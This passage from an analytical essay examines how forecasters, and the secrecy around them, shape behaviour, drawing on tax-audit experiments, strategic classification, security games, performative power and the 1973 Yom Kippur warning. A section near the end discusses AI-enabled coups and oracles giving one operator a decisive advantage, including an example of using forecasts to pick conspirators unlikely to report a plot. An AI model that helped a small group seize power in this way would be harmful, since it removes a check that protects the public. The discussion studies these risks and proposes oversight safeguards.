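The last row also requires the rival to believe that the government will use the warnings. Even an excellent forecaster deters nobody if the cabinet is known for ignoring advice. Knowing exactly how the government uses the forecaster could help the rival. If it learns that the cabinet never mobilises at a forecast below 25%, it can try to keep its preparations just quiet enough for the forecast to stay below that level.

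A forecaster can deter attacks even if it doesn't work. If it is useless, an attack still has a 70% chance of success, but a rival who believes the chance is 20% will not attack. Kotowski and co-authors describe something similar in *Audits as Signals*, an economic model of tax bureaus whose skill at detecting false returns is unknown to taxpayers. A weak bureau can make people more honest by imitating a strong one. But a single sceptical rival can expose the forecaster's owner's bluff by attacking.

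### Evasion, false alarms and early attacks

A rival that knows about the forecaster may keep its goal but change its methods to try to avoid detection. For example, it could send orders by courier if it thinks the forecaster relies on intercepted messages.

A rival that knows about the forecaster can also feed it false signals. Suppose an attack comes in 1% of months, and troops gather at the border before every attack and in 2% of months without one. A gathering then raises the risk to about 34%, enough for a cabinet with a 25% threshold to mobilise. If the rival holds so many exercises that troops gather in 20% of peaceful months, a gathering raises the risk to only about 5%. That is below the cabinet's threshold, so the forecaster can be accurate about the odds and still give no useful warning.

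A third response is to strike before the forecaster is ready. Suppose the rival planned to wait until next year, when it expected its chance of success to rise to 80%, making an attack worth 6. It then hears that the government will have a working forecaster by then. Waiting is now worth 0, because the rival won't attack once the forecaster is running, but attacking today is still worth 4. The rival therefore attacks today, so the announcement causes the war that the forecaster was supposed to prevent. A government that wants to deter attacks should announce its forecaster only once the forecaster works.

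The rival may also build its own forecaster, partly to predict what the government will do after reading its own forecasts. The two forecasters would then have to predict each other, like the two companies' oracles.

Finally, the rival can treat the government's inaction as a forecast. Suppose the forecaster detects five out of seven planned attacks, and an attack always fails if the army has mobilised. The two undetected attacks each have a 70% chance of success, so the overall chance is 20%, as before. But if mobilisation is visible, the rival can prepare, watch the barracks, and call off the attack if the army moves. It then attacks only in the two cases out of seven where the forecaster missed its preparations, and each of those attacks is worth 4. Preparing is therefore worth about 1.1 on average, if preparations cost nothing, and the rival is no longer deterred. Deterrence would work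 better here if the rival knew about the forecaster but couldn't tell whether it had given a warning.

### Taxpayers who know they won't be audited

Tax collection provides evidence for this last point. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a formula to pick out the most suspicious tax returns. It publishes how often it audits each income class but keeps the formula secret (Tan and Yim, 2011, *Can Transparency Hurt?*). Taxpayers therefore know that a kind of forecaster exists, but not how it rates them.

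Audits may affect people who are never audited more than those who are. In *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*, Alm, Jackson and McKee cite an estimate from American state data that each dollar collected through audits brings in another six through these indirect effects. In their own laboratory experiment, the figure was roughly four. These estimates reflect the effect of everything people know about auditing, including what they hear from other taxpayers, so they can't show how much is due to the formula.

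Alm and McKee's *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance* describes another experiment, which tested what happens when people learn in advance whom the authority will audit. Alm and McKee paid 144 students to sort numbers, and the students then decided how much of their earnings to report for tax. A computer chose whom to audit by drawing a ball from an animated bingo cage, with the chance of an audit set between 5% and 40%. In some sessions it drew the ball before the students filed their returns, and in others afterwards.

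When the draw came before reporting, nearly all the students who knew they faced an audit reported everything. But those who knew they were safe reported less, and overall compliance fell. At an audit rate of 30%, 70% of people learn from an early draw that they can cheat without risk, while a late draw leaves everyone uncertain. A rival who sees quiet barracks is reassured in the same way.

Alm and McKee ran the experiment partly because of a real trial in Minnesota, where the state wrote to a sample of taxpayers to warn that it would closely examine their returns. People with low and middle incomes then reported more, but those with high incomes reported less. The trial couldn't show what people would do if they knew about the letters but hadn't received one. Alm and McKee expect that, if the state kept sending letters, people who didn't get one would learn that their returns were less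 likely to be closely examined.

Revealing the rule seems to do less harm than revealing its result for each person. Tan and Yim put people in groups of eight and had a computer audit some of those who reported a low income. They told some groups only the average chance of an audit, and told others the whole rule, that the auditor could check up to a fixed number of suspicious reports and would choose at random if there were more. Compliance was 39% in the first case and 43% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the agency's fear that openness would encourage cheating, but the rule in the experiment was very simple. A cheat could learn much more about avoiding an audit from a formula that scored particular deductions.

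In Alm, Jackson and McKee's experiment, too, announcing the audit rate raised compliance on balance, while announcing the number of audits in the previous round did not. Messages between taxpayers had a considerable effect. Compliance rose when people heard that someone else had been audited or had paid in full, and fell when they heard that someone had escaped an audit or cheated. An operator that keeps every answer secret can therefore still have little control over what people believe about its forecaster.

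Those beliefs may not involve much calculation. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial, run with a tax authority, in which 20,440 small and medium-sized firms received letters. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but they did not seem to weigh the odds and the penalty as the standard theory predicts. The researchers think the messages frightened firms into neglecting the probabilities. If so, real rivals may not follow the 40% threshold in the deterrence example, and an overrated forecaster could deter them for a long time.

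### Learning a rule from its results

Computer scientists study a similar problem in classifiers, programs that sort people, such as those that approve or refuse loans. Applicants may game the rule a classifier uses, for instance by moving money between accounts before they apply. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the lender hides the rule to prevent this, applicants try to learn it and game what they have learned. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that results from hiding the rule, and gives conditions under which this price is positive, so that the lender would predict more accurately by publishing the rule.

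Publishing a cutoff can help a lender make fewer mistakes. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is 600 or more, and anyone can add up to 50 points by cosmetic means. If it publishes a cutoff of 650, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes. If it hides that cutoff, an applicant with a true score of 620 may guess that she is already safe, do nothing, and be refused. The cutoff is set high to allow for gaming, so it works only if applicants know how much gaming they need to do.

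When the current rule is hidden, people can still learn from old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models applicants who can't see the present classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In this model, secrecy can multiply the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes, and one of the factors grows with the weight applicants give to older rules. People who see only the results for applicants like themselves may also learn less than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which this unequal access leads to unfair results between groups.

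According to *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), opacity can protect a decision-maker against the worst cases but also reduces its control over how people adapt. One method in the paper occasionally approves everybody. When applicants know this, they have no reason to disguise themselves, so the decision-maker learns what they are really like. This works because lenders and creditworthy applicants partly want the same thing, whereas an army planning a surprise attack shares no such interest with its target.

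### When it pays to hide a patrol

How far the two sides' interests conflict also matters in game theory. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) compares hiding a defence with announcing it. In its example, a police station protects three districts with one patrol on half of all days and two patrols on the others. Attacking an unguarded district gains the attacker 12 if it is A or B and 2 if it is C. The police lose whatever the attacker gains, and a patrol in the attacked district stops the attack completely.

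If the attacker always knows how many patrols there are and how the police share them out, the police lose 6 on average with one patrol and 1.5 with two. If the second patrol works in plain clothes, the attacker sees one patrol every day. He still prefers A or B, where he expects to gain 3, to C, where he would gain 2. But on days with two patrols, the police put one in each of A and B, so he gains nothing. The average loss to the police falls from 3.75 to 3.

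Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of secrecy is never worse than announcement if one side's loss is always the other's gain. But if the police also gain 8 from catching the attacker in C and have two patrols, they would do better to show both and leave C lightly guarded, so that he goes there. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, secrecy was better only when the two sides' interests were almost completely opposed.

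The surprise attack is unlikely to meet that condition, because both governments may prefer peace to an attack that fails. In the police example, the attacker has to attack somewhere, so he can't be deterred altogether. A hidden forecaster is therefore better for catching an enemy who will attack anyway, while a known one is more useful for deterrence.

### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

Deterrence can also affect people who were doing nothing wrong. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the American National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. The monitoring had begun earlier, so the main change that month was in what the public knew. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether people then became less willing to read about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. It compared traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related topics,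 such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the disclosures.

He found an immediate and statistically significant fall. Common Dreams (2016) puts it at 20%, and Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) at nearly 30%. The fall also seemed to last. If the disclosures caused it, many readers avoided the articles because someone might be watching, without knowing whether anyone had judged them suspicious.

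It is far from certain that knowing about the surveillance caused the drop in Wikipedia traffic. Motherboard points out that many other things affect what people do online, and Penney himself wrote of "a possible chill". Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so traffic might have dropped anyway. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that an earlier study of Google searches found only a brief dip, and adds that Wikipedia's records are more detailed. The agency was also collecting information, not just making forecasts, and some readers may simply have disliked being watched. Penney's study makes an existence effect plausible but can't establish its size.

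### Belief in a predictor

A recent experiment comes closer to isolating belief in a forecaster. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let participants take either two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted they would leave Box A. They weren't told the prediction, and their choice couldn't change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a long-standing puzzle in decision theory.

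In the first study, 41% of participants left the dollar behind, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a second, larger study, 42% to 45% left it behind with the AI, compared with 15% with a random generator. The AI did not actually predict anything.

On average, people expected the AI to be right only about 62% of the time. Even someone who treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should leave Box A only if she thinks the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. At 62%, she would expect to earn $1.86 by leaving it and $2.14 by taking both boxes. People who left the dollar and people who took it gave similar estimates. Believing that something has predicted them seems to affect people in a way that their estimates of its accuracy don't explain.

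Predictions by human experts have this effect too. In imaginary scenarios, people chose whether to take an extra option, such as attending a second job interview when the first company had already predicted their choice and made its decision. They gave up the extra option 27% of the time after an AI prediction, 37% after a human expert's prediction, and 11% with no prediction. Whenever there was a prediction, people thought somebody had used it to decide what they would get. The experiments therefore don't show that people would change their behaviour for a forecaster whose predictions nobody used.

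In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, John Maxwell argues that a forecasting machine's belief in a predictor could also produce self-fulfilling prophecies, even if the machine doesn't know that its own answers affect anything. The machine only needs to know of a predictor, or expect one to be built, and to have learned that the predictor's "predictions always seem to come true".

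Case B, where mobilising provokes the rival, shows how this might work. Suppose machine A forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. It works on the assumption that the cabinet will consult machine B, which is always right. A story in which B forecasts 40% is implausible, because the cabinet would then mobilise, making the risk of war 95%. So A revises B's forecast to 95%, which makes the story consistent. A story in which B forecasts 10% and the army stays in barracks is equally consistent. A may end with either story, depending on where it started. If A forecasts war and the cabinet reads the forecast, the cabinet will mobilise, whether or not B exists.

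The argument depends on how the machine forecasts. Maxwell assumes that it repeatedly revises its story to make the parts agree. In reply to a reader, he conceded that this wouldn't always lead to a self-fulfilling forecast, but he still thought a good search would tend to find one, since such stories are among the most plausible. His remedy is to ask what would happen if people ignored this predictor and every other one, and then to ask separately about each action they might take. This resembles a conditional forecast, but it also assumes that no other predictor has any influence.

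### An effect of the institution

One objection is that the existence effect isn't influence by forecasts at all. Burglars avoid a street with a police station, but nobody concludes that police reports are the cause. The switched-off computer hall deters people as well as a real forecaster does, so the cause must be the institution and what people believe about it. King and Mertens argue that a prediction has an effect only when somebody relies on it, and in the deterrence example there isn't yet a prediction to rely on.

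This is right. If the rival reacts in the same way whatever the forecast is, the predictor can't use that reaction to choose between peace and war. The reaction changes which forecast is correct, as a new fence would change a forecast of burglaries, but there is still exactly one correct forecast.

The usual remedies, withholding the forecaster's answers and rewarding accuracy differently, don't stop people from reacting to its existence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody has read its answer, but people in that world still know that the oracle exists. An operator who wants to avoid this effect has to hide the forecaster itself, persuade others that it is weak, or not build it.

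The distinction becomes less clear over time, because a forecaster's reputation can depend on its past answers. Suppose a ministry tests two forecasters in similar crises, and both always give the correct probability of attack. Rivals fear the first, perhaps because they have worked out that its warnings foiled earlier attacks, and they attack in only 5% of its crises. They have never heard of the second and attack in 30% of its crises. Under squared error, the first has an expected loss of about 0.05 and the second 0.21, because outcomes are easier to predict when attacks are rare. If the ministry keeps whichever forecaster has the lower loss, it will keep the feared one, even though both gave correct probabilities. The ministry has then selected a forecaster for its effect on rivals, even if no single answer influenced them in these crises.

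## Whether a single powerful reader concentrates influence

Giving a forecast only to the operator might concentrate influence in two ways: by giving the predictor more influence over events than publication would, or by giving the operator more power over everybody else. Either can happen without the other. A trader with a reliable secret weather forecast can get rich even though the forecaster has no effect on the weather. A cabinet that mobilises whenever its predictor forecasts war gives the predictor a great deal of influence, but may end up at war without gaining anything.

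### Leverage and responsiveness

When only the operator reads a forecast, its effect is the product of two numbers, and the same calculation extends to any number of readers. Each reader has a leverage L, which is how much the event's probability changes if that reader acts. Each also has a responsiveness S, which is how much the reader's chance of acting changes when a high forecast replaces a low one. The predictor's influence over the event is then roughly

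influence = L₁S₁ + L₂S₂ + L₃S₃ + …

These invented figures compare one operator with two kinds of public.

| Audience | Total leverage | Responsiveness | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A public that mostly ignores the forecast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A public that panics together | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The public as a whole has more leverage than the operator, but the operator takes the forecast seriously. A predictor has more than four times as much influence over him as over an indifferent public, but only slightly more than half as much as over a panicking one. His responsiveness could also be close to 1 if he acts only when the forecast crosses a threshold and the forecast is near it.

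The table treats the audiences as alternatives, but an operator can also read a published forecast. If the indifferent public pushes the outcome in the same direction as the operator, publication gives the predictor an influence of 0.49, more than it had when the forecast was secret. Restricting the forecast to the operator therefore increases the predictor's influence only if publication would have weakened the operator's response or led other people to work against it.

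Publishing a forecast could plausibly reduce its total effect in two ways. If outside experts can find mistakes in it, the operator's responsiveness might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the total would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.29. Or the operator might respond as before while protesters reduce the effect by nine points, leaving 0.31. But publication can also make an operator more responsive, as George W. Bush suggested when he wrote that the 2007 estimate on Iran had tied his hands.

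The formula is less reliable for a panic. Adding the operator's 0.40 to the panicking public's 0.72 gives a change in probability of 1.12, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The error comes from treating each reader's leverage as fixed. One depositor's withdrawal does almost nothing to a sound bank unless thousands of others withdraw too, so her leverage depends on what they do.

### Why a crowd can overreact

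Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show how rational people can give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves. In their model, each person tries to match an unknown quantity, such as the true value of an asset, while also staying close to what everyone else does. Everyone sees the same public signal about the quantity, and each person also has a private signal. Both signals contain random errors. The public signal is more useful for guessing what other people will do, because they have all seen it.

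Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private one, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching other people. The weight that each person gives to the public signal is then

α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the public and private signals are equally precise and people don't care about matching each other, the public signal gets half the weight. If r, the weight people put on matching each other, is 0.8, the public signal gets five sixths. A public forecast that is 12 points too high then raises the average action by 10 points instead of 6, since errors in the private signals cancel out across a large crowd.

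An operator who is the only reader of a forecast has no other readers to match, so he lacks that reason to overreact. This supports the view that publishing a forecast can give a predictor more influence than keeping it secret.

The effect reverses when people do better by avoiding what others do, as the drivers choosing between two roads do. Morris and Shin find that such people rely too much on their private information. If avoiding others matters as much to them as matching the unknown quantity, and the public and private signals are equally precise, they give the public signal a third of the weight instead of half. A public forecast is therefore likely to affect depositors more than drivers, even if both groups consider it equally accurate.

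Overreaction to a published forecast doesn't always do harm. Morris and Shin measure harm by the average squared distance between people's actions and the true quantity. When r, the weight people put on matching each other's actions, is 0.8, a published forecast only a tenth as precise as each person's private information raises this error by 56% compared with publishing nothing, while one as precise as the private information lowers it by 28%.

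By Morris and Shin's formula, publication beats silence whenever α/β is greater than 2r − 1, where α is the precision of the public forecast, β is the precision of each person's own information, and r is the weight people put on matching each other's actions. Since r is less than 1, a public forecast at least as precise as each person's own information always helps. Svensson's comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), calls their paper "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con" in its subtitle and argues that public authorities usually know enough for publication to help.

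A good oracle should pass this test easily, because people would consult it only if it knew more than they did. But Morris and Shin's model assumes that people's actions don't change the quantity being forecast. In a bank run, withdrawals destroy a bank that was sound when the forecast came out, so a forecaster's superior knowledge doesn't make publication safe. The model is better evidence about how strongly the public will respond to a forecast than about whether the response will do damage.

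### What performative power measures

A related measure comes from research on digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change per participant that it could cause by choosing among its possible actions. In symbols,

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes participant u now, z_f(u) describes the same participant after the firm takes action f, and "dist" is the measure of change the investigator chooses. E is the expected value.

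The idea that a forecaster's influence depends on who else is forecasting is much older. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones in 1928. They give the example of a traffic service used by millions of drivers, which would have less effect on traffic if a competitor took some of its users.

They also estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect by changing its search results. Suppose 80% of the site's visits come from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is in one of the top two positions. If the site would lose about 53% of that 70% by being moved down, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic. The 53% is based on an online experiment, but the other figures are assumptions. As with leverage and responsiveness, the product is large only if both the share of traffic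 and the effect on each visit are large.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm has the most power when it can treat each participant differently. Suppose people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each would raise their score by up to ten points to be accepted for a service. A single cutoff of 60 affects only those who start between 50 and 60. They gain five points on average, so the average gain across the population is half a point. If the firm can instead set each person's cutoff ten points above their present score, everyone gains ten points, and the firm has 20 times as much power.

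A predictor can similarly tailor a confined forecast to its reader. If it knows that the cabinet mobilises at 25%, it can give exactly that figure. A published forecast reaches readers with many different thresholds, so no single figure will suit them all. Publication also prevents an oracle with 1,000 customers from telling each of them something different, which they would otherwise discover only by comparing answers.

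Competition reduces a firm's performative power. In Hardt and colleagues' model, two firms set cutoffs and people choose the firm with the lower one. The firms undercut each other until neither can lower its cutoff without losing money. If one then raises its cutoff, people switch to the other instead of changing their scores, so neither firm has any performative power. An operator who can consult a second forecaster may get some of the same protection, although a cabinet choosing between warnings isn't much like a customer choosing between cutoffs. The second forecaster must also be independent. Hardt and colleagues note that colluding firms can regain the power of a monopoly, and two copies of one model may give the same slanted answer without colluding.

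Another of their theorems puts a limit on a firm's incentive to steer people. If small changes in the data cause only small changes in the firm's prediction loss, the accuracy it can gain by steering is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with no such power therefore gains no accuracy by trying to steer people.

Applying the measure to a secret forecast requires deciding who the participants are. If they are the members of a cabinet, and the change measured is whether they support mobilisation, the predictor's power could be at its maximum even if mobilising doesn't affect the risk of war. If they are the country's citizens, and the change measured is each one's risk of suffering an attack, the result includes the operator's leverage, which the first choice leaves out. Power in Case B is then 0.85, because the two correct forecasts lead to risks of 10% and 95%.

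High power doesn't necessarily mean harm. A warning that saves a city scores as highly on power as one that destroys it. Hardt and colleagues call harm and power "two distinct normative concepts". Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, similarly ask developers to assess the strength of a prediction's influence separately from its impact.

Performative power is easiest to measure when people don't affect one another. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of about 21%. To apply this result to a whole population, they assume that the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on. That assumption fails for bank depositors. If researchers privately told 100 depositors that their bank was weak, at most 100 would withdraw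 their money, but telling 100,000 at once could close the bank. A war forecast given to a single cabinet raises a different problem, because researchers can't average its response over thousands of cabinets.

### Foreknowledge that pays only its holder

An operator can gain power from a forecast even when the predictor cannot influence the event. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an example about corn. Everyone in a community has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have another 200 units if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn next year, but only in one kind of weather. A good-weather claim costs 0.3 units of corn today and a bad-weather claim costs 0.5.

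Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He sells his claims to the 80 bad-weather units, which he knows are worthless, for 40 units and uses those to buy another 133 good-weather units. Next year he has about 333 units instead of 200. The forecast has produced no extra corn, so other people lose what he gains.

If everyone had learned the same thing, bad-weather claims would have become worthless at once, so nobody could have sold them and everyone would have ended the year with 200 units. Hirshleifer concludes that in a world where people only trade, the community as a whole gains nothing from the forecast, whether one person has it or everybody does, so any resources it spends on getting it are wasted.

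Secrecy does more harm once people can also decide what to grow. Suppose each person can plant one unit of corn today and get back 2.5 units next year, but must choose between a crop that grows only in good weather and one that grows only in bad weather. At the original prices, claims to the good-weather harvest are worth 0.75 units today and claims to the bad-weather harvest are worth 1.25, so everyone plants for bad weather. A public forecast of good weather would make them all switch to the crop that will grow. But a person who learns the forecast secretly still plants for bad weather, because he can sell the claims to a harvest he knows will fail. The whole community therefore plants the wrong crop.

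A trader with a secret forecast may not want to keep it secret for long. If he spends all his wealth, worth 200 units, on good-weather claims at 0.3 and then announces the forecast, their price rises to 0.5 and his holdings are worth 333 units. Hirshleifer points out that an informed person has every reason to publicise the information after placing his bets. An operator with a secret forecast can therefore also profit from choosing when everybody else finds out.

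Hirshleifer's informed trader can't change the weather and, unlike the trader in Kyle's model, is too small to move prices. But a minister who secretly learns that a bank will fail may be able to save it. Private foreknowledge can therefore benefit other people if its holder can change the event and wants to do so for their sake, though secrecy makes his aims harder for others to check.

### Exclusive access and seizures of power

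In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that even a perfectly working oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions, would be a source of great power. It might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Bostrom adds that the restriction gives limited protection against an operator who uses the answers foolishly.

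*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. One danger it identifies is exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. People who seize power have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that check.

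A forecast could weaken the same check without replacing anyone. Suppose a plotter needs ten officers, and each one he approaches has an independent 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that none of them does is about 35%. If an oracle can privately identify ten officers who each have only a 1% chance of reporting him, that chance rises to about 90%. The oracle hasn't influenced the officers, and they don't know that anyone has made forecasts about them. Publishing the forecasts would also show the government whom to watch.

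But the plotter still has to persuade people to act, and those people can change their minds. An oracle that only answers questions therefore threatens this check less than AI systems that can do the work themselves, which are important to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument. The difference is smaller if its answers include workable plans for a weapon or a cyberattack, since a few people might be able to carry those out.

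Companies already decide who may use some of their most capable models. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* discusses Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to its Claude Mythos model for defensive purposes. The post argues that such a model could let a smaller group carry out coordinated attacks on important digital infrastructure, which would make some kinds of coup more plausible. This and similar restricted releases in 2026 limit who can use a capability, but they don't involve giving an operator a forecast and withholding it from the people it concerns. They are relevant here only because they show a developer can choose to give a small group an advantage, in this case to protect others.

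### Audiences between one reader and everybody

Defenders of confinement have good answers to some of these worries. A dozen officials can learn to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, and to remember that a 30% risk shouldn't reassure them, but nobody can train a whole country this way. A small office can also record every question it asks and every answer it gets. An inquiry could then discover, for instance, that the cabinet never asked what would happen if it didn't mobilise. But other people can use the record to hold the operator to account only if they have the right to read it.

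Publication can also help an attacker. A forecast of which power station's failure would cause the longest blackout is as useful to a saboteur as to the engineers who protect the station. In Case B, a leak could triple the risk of war even though the army stayed in barracks. If these were the only considerations, the operator should tell nobody. But the operator can also take a middle course and share a forecast with a few outsiders who have a duty to keep it secret.

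A law might require the operator to show the forecast to a judge before acting on it, as American agencies must do with applications for secret surveillance warrants. In the earlier example, the operator's leverage was 0.5 and his responsiveness 0.8, so a forecast's influence was 0.40. If he can act only with the judge's approval, and she approves 90% of sound forecasts and 40% of misleading ones, the influence of a sound forecast falls to 0.36 and that of a misleading one to 0.16. If she approved everything, the predictor would have as much influence as before. The same might happen if she checked the forecast by asking the same predictor, so she needs evidence from another source.

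A legislature could instead give a small committee the right to see every question and answer. The committee could limit the operator's power even without a veto. If it had read the forecasts about the ten officers, it could have warned the government or removed the officers from their commands. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly recommends sharing advanced capabilities among several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access.

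Wider access also reduces the private profit from foreknowledge. If enough of Hirshleifer's traders knew the weather would be good, their buying would raise the price of good-weather claims. Each trader would make less money, and other people would have more reason to plant the crop suited to that weather. Hirshleifer expects even partial disclosure to have some of this effect.

Consulting more readers takes time, and each one might leak the forecast or start to influence the others. Allied governments that want to act together have the same incentive as the agents in Morris and Shin's model to give a shared forecast too much weight, because each expects the others to follow it. Readers with conflicting interests are less likely to overweight the forecast. An opposition party has a reason to look for mistakes in a forecast that suits the government, and to notice if the government is using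 the forecast against the opposition.

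## Telling an averted event from a mistaken forecast

An opposition party looking for mistakes in a secret forecast has to compare it with what happened, but the comparison may not show whether the forecast was wrong, even if the party can read every document. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely. Israel called up some reserves, which is expensive because reservists have to leave their jobs. Mid-May passed without an attack.

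In the usual account, these measures deterred Egypt and Syria. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this, using the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not expect an immediate war and that their measures were mostly meant for the medium and long term. It also argues that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, not because of the warning. On this reading, the alert was limited and there was little for it to avert.

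The dispute also affects Zeira's record. If Egypt had no plan to attack that May, he was right. If the alert deterred an attack, his forecast came true only because Dayan and Elazar didn't follow it.

Egypt and Syria did attack on 6 October. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, Israeli commanders had come to believe that both were deterred, and this belief gained most of its strength that spring, when the forecast of no war proved correct. But "Egypt was deterred" can mean that the alert stopped an attack, which is a reason to mobilise at the next warning, or that Israel's ordinary strength was enough, which is a reason not to.

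It is hard to tell how much the false alarm in May contributed to the failure in October. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, found that military intelligence still put the probability of war at "low" or "lower than low" on the day before the attack. It gave three reasons: the analysts clung to a theory that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, Zeira had promised more warning than he could guarantee, and his staff explained away the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones. The May alarm could have encouraged the third mistake, but the commission did not list it as a reason. Elazar was also still taking precautions. Shmuel Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, notes that he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October despite the intelligence estimate.

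### Three voters and one result

The philosopher Kopec uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a prediction's outcome reveals about the theory behind it. This ratio is the probability of the outcome if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

In his example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing fair coins. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. When nobody hears the prediction, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if A votes for X, because X then loses only if B and C both choose Y. If A votes for Y, X needs both other votes and has a 1/4 chance. A win for X is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so it is fairly good evidence for the theory.

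If the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker, the ratio depends on how the voters react.

| Reaction to the prediction | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X outright | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A announces her vote first; if it is for Y, B and C both vote for X | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A announces her vote first; if it is for X, B and C both join her | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

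Someone who starts with a 50% belief in the theory should raise it to 75% if X wins and nobody heard the prediction. In the other three cases, the belief should move to about 67%, 43% and 80%. The 43% in the third row means that X's victory there is evidence against the theory that predicted it. If the announcement guaranteed that X would win, the ratio would be 1 and X's victory would not be evidence either way.

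A secret forecast has the same problem if the operator acts on it. Suppose an analyst's theory is that a rival has decided to attack, and an inquiry initially gives the theory a 50% chance. If nobody interferes, a rival that has decided to attack does so 90% of the time, and one that has made no such decision never attacks. If the government does nothing and no attack comes, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the inquiry should lower its estimate to about 9%. Now suppose the government mobilises, and as a result only 10% of planned attacks go ahead. The chance of seeing no attack is then 90% if the theory is true and 100% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and the estimate falls only to about 47%.

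An inquiry that thought mobilising made no difference would still lower its estimate to 9%. So two historians can agree about everything that happened in May 1973 but disagree about whether the warning was sound, because they disagree about deterrence. The absence of an attack afterwards can't resolve that disagreement, since it is evidence of deterrence only if Egypt was going to attack.

An attack can be just as uninformative. Suppose mobilising alarms the rival so much that it attacks 95% of the time if it had already decided to and 80% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio after an attack is then about 1.2, so the inquiry's estimate that the rival had already decided to attack rises only from 50% to 54%, whereas an attack without mobilisation would have proved it.

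Kopec's calculation accounts for whether the analyst announced the prediction. When only the operator reads it, the inquiry has to consider what the operator did and have some idea of how the rival responds to that. Kopec also warns that his method doesn't extend to probability forecasts such as "a 40% chance of attack", which he thinks need scoring rules.

### A predictor that passes its tests

The usual check on probability forecasts is calibration, which means whether they match how often the events happen. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always pass this check, to within a small error, no matter how strongly its forecasts influence events.

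In each round of the method, the forecaster uses a rule to produce a forecast, observes the outcome, and revises the rule so that its past errors tend to cancel out. It keeps every round's rule and picks one at random for each new case. The limit on its average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The forecasts can be calibrated within many separate groups of cases as well as overall. Unlike the 1954 theorem, the proof allows outcomes to jump when a forecast crosses a threshold. But it assumes that the cases keep coming from the same source and that a forecast can't change the facts on which it was based.

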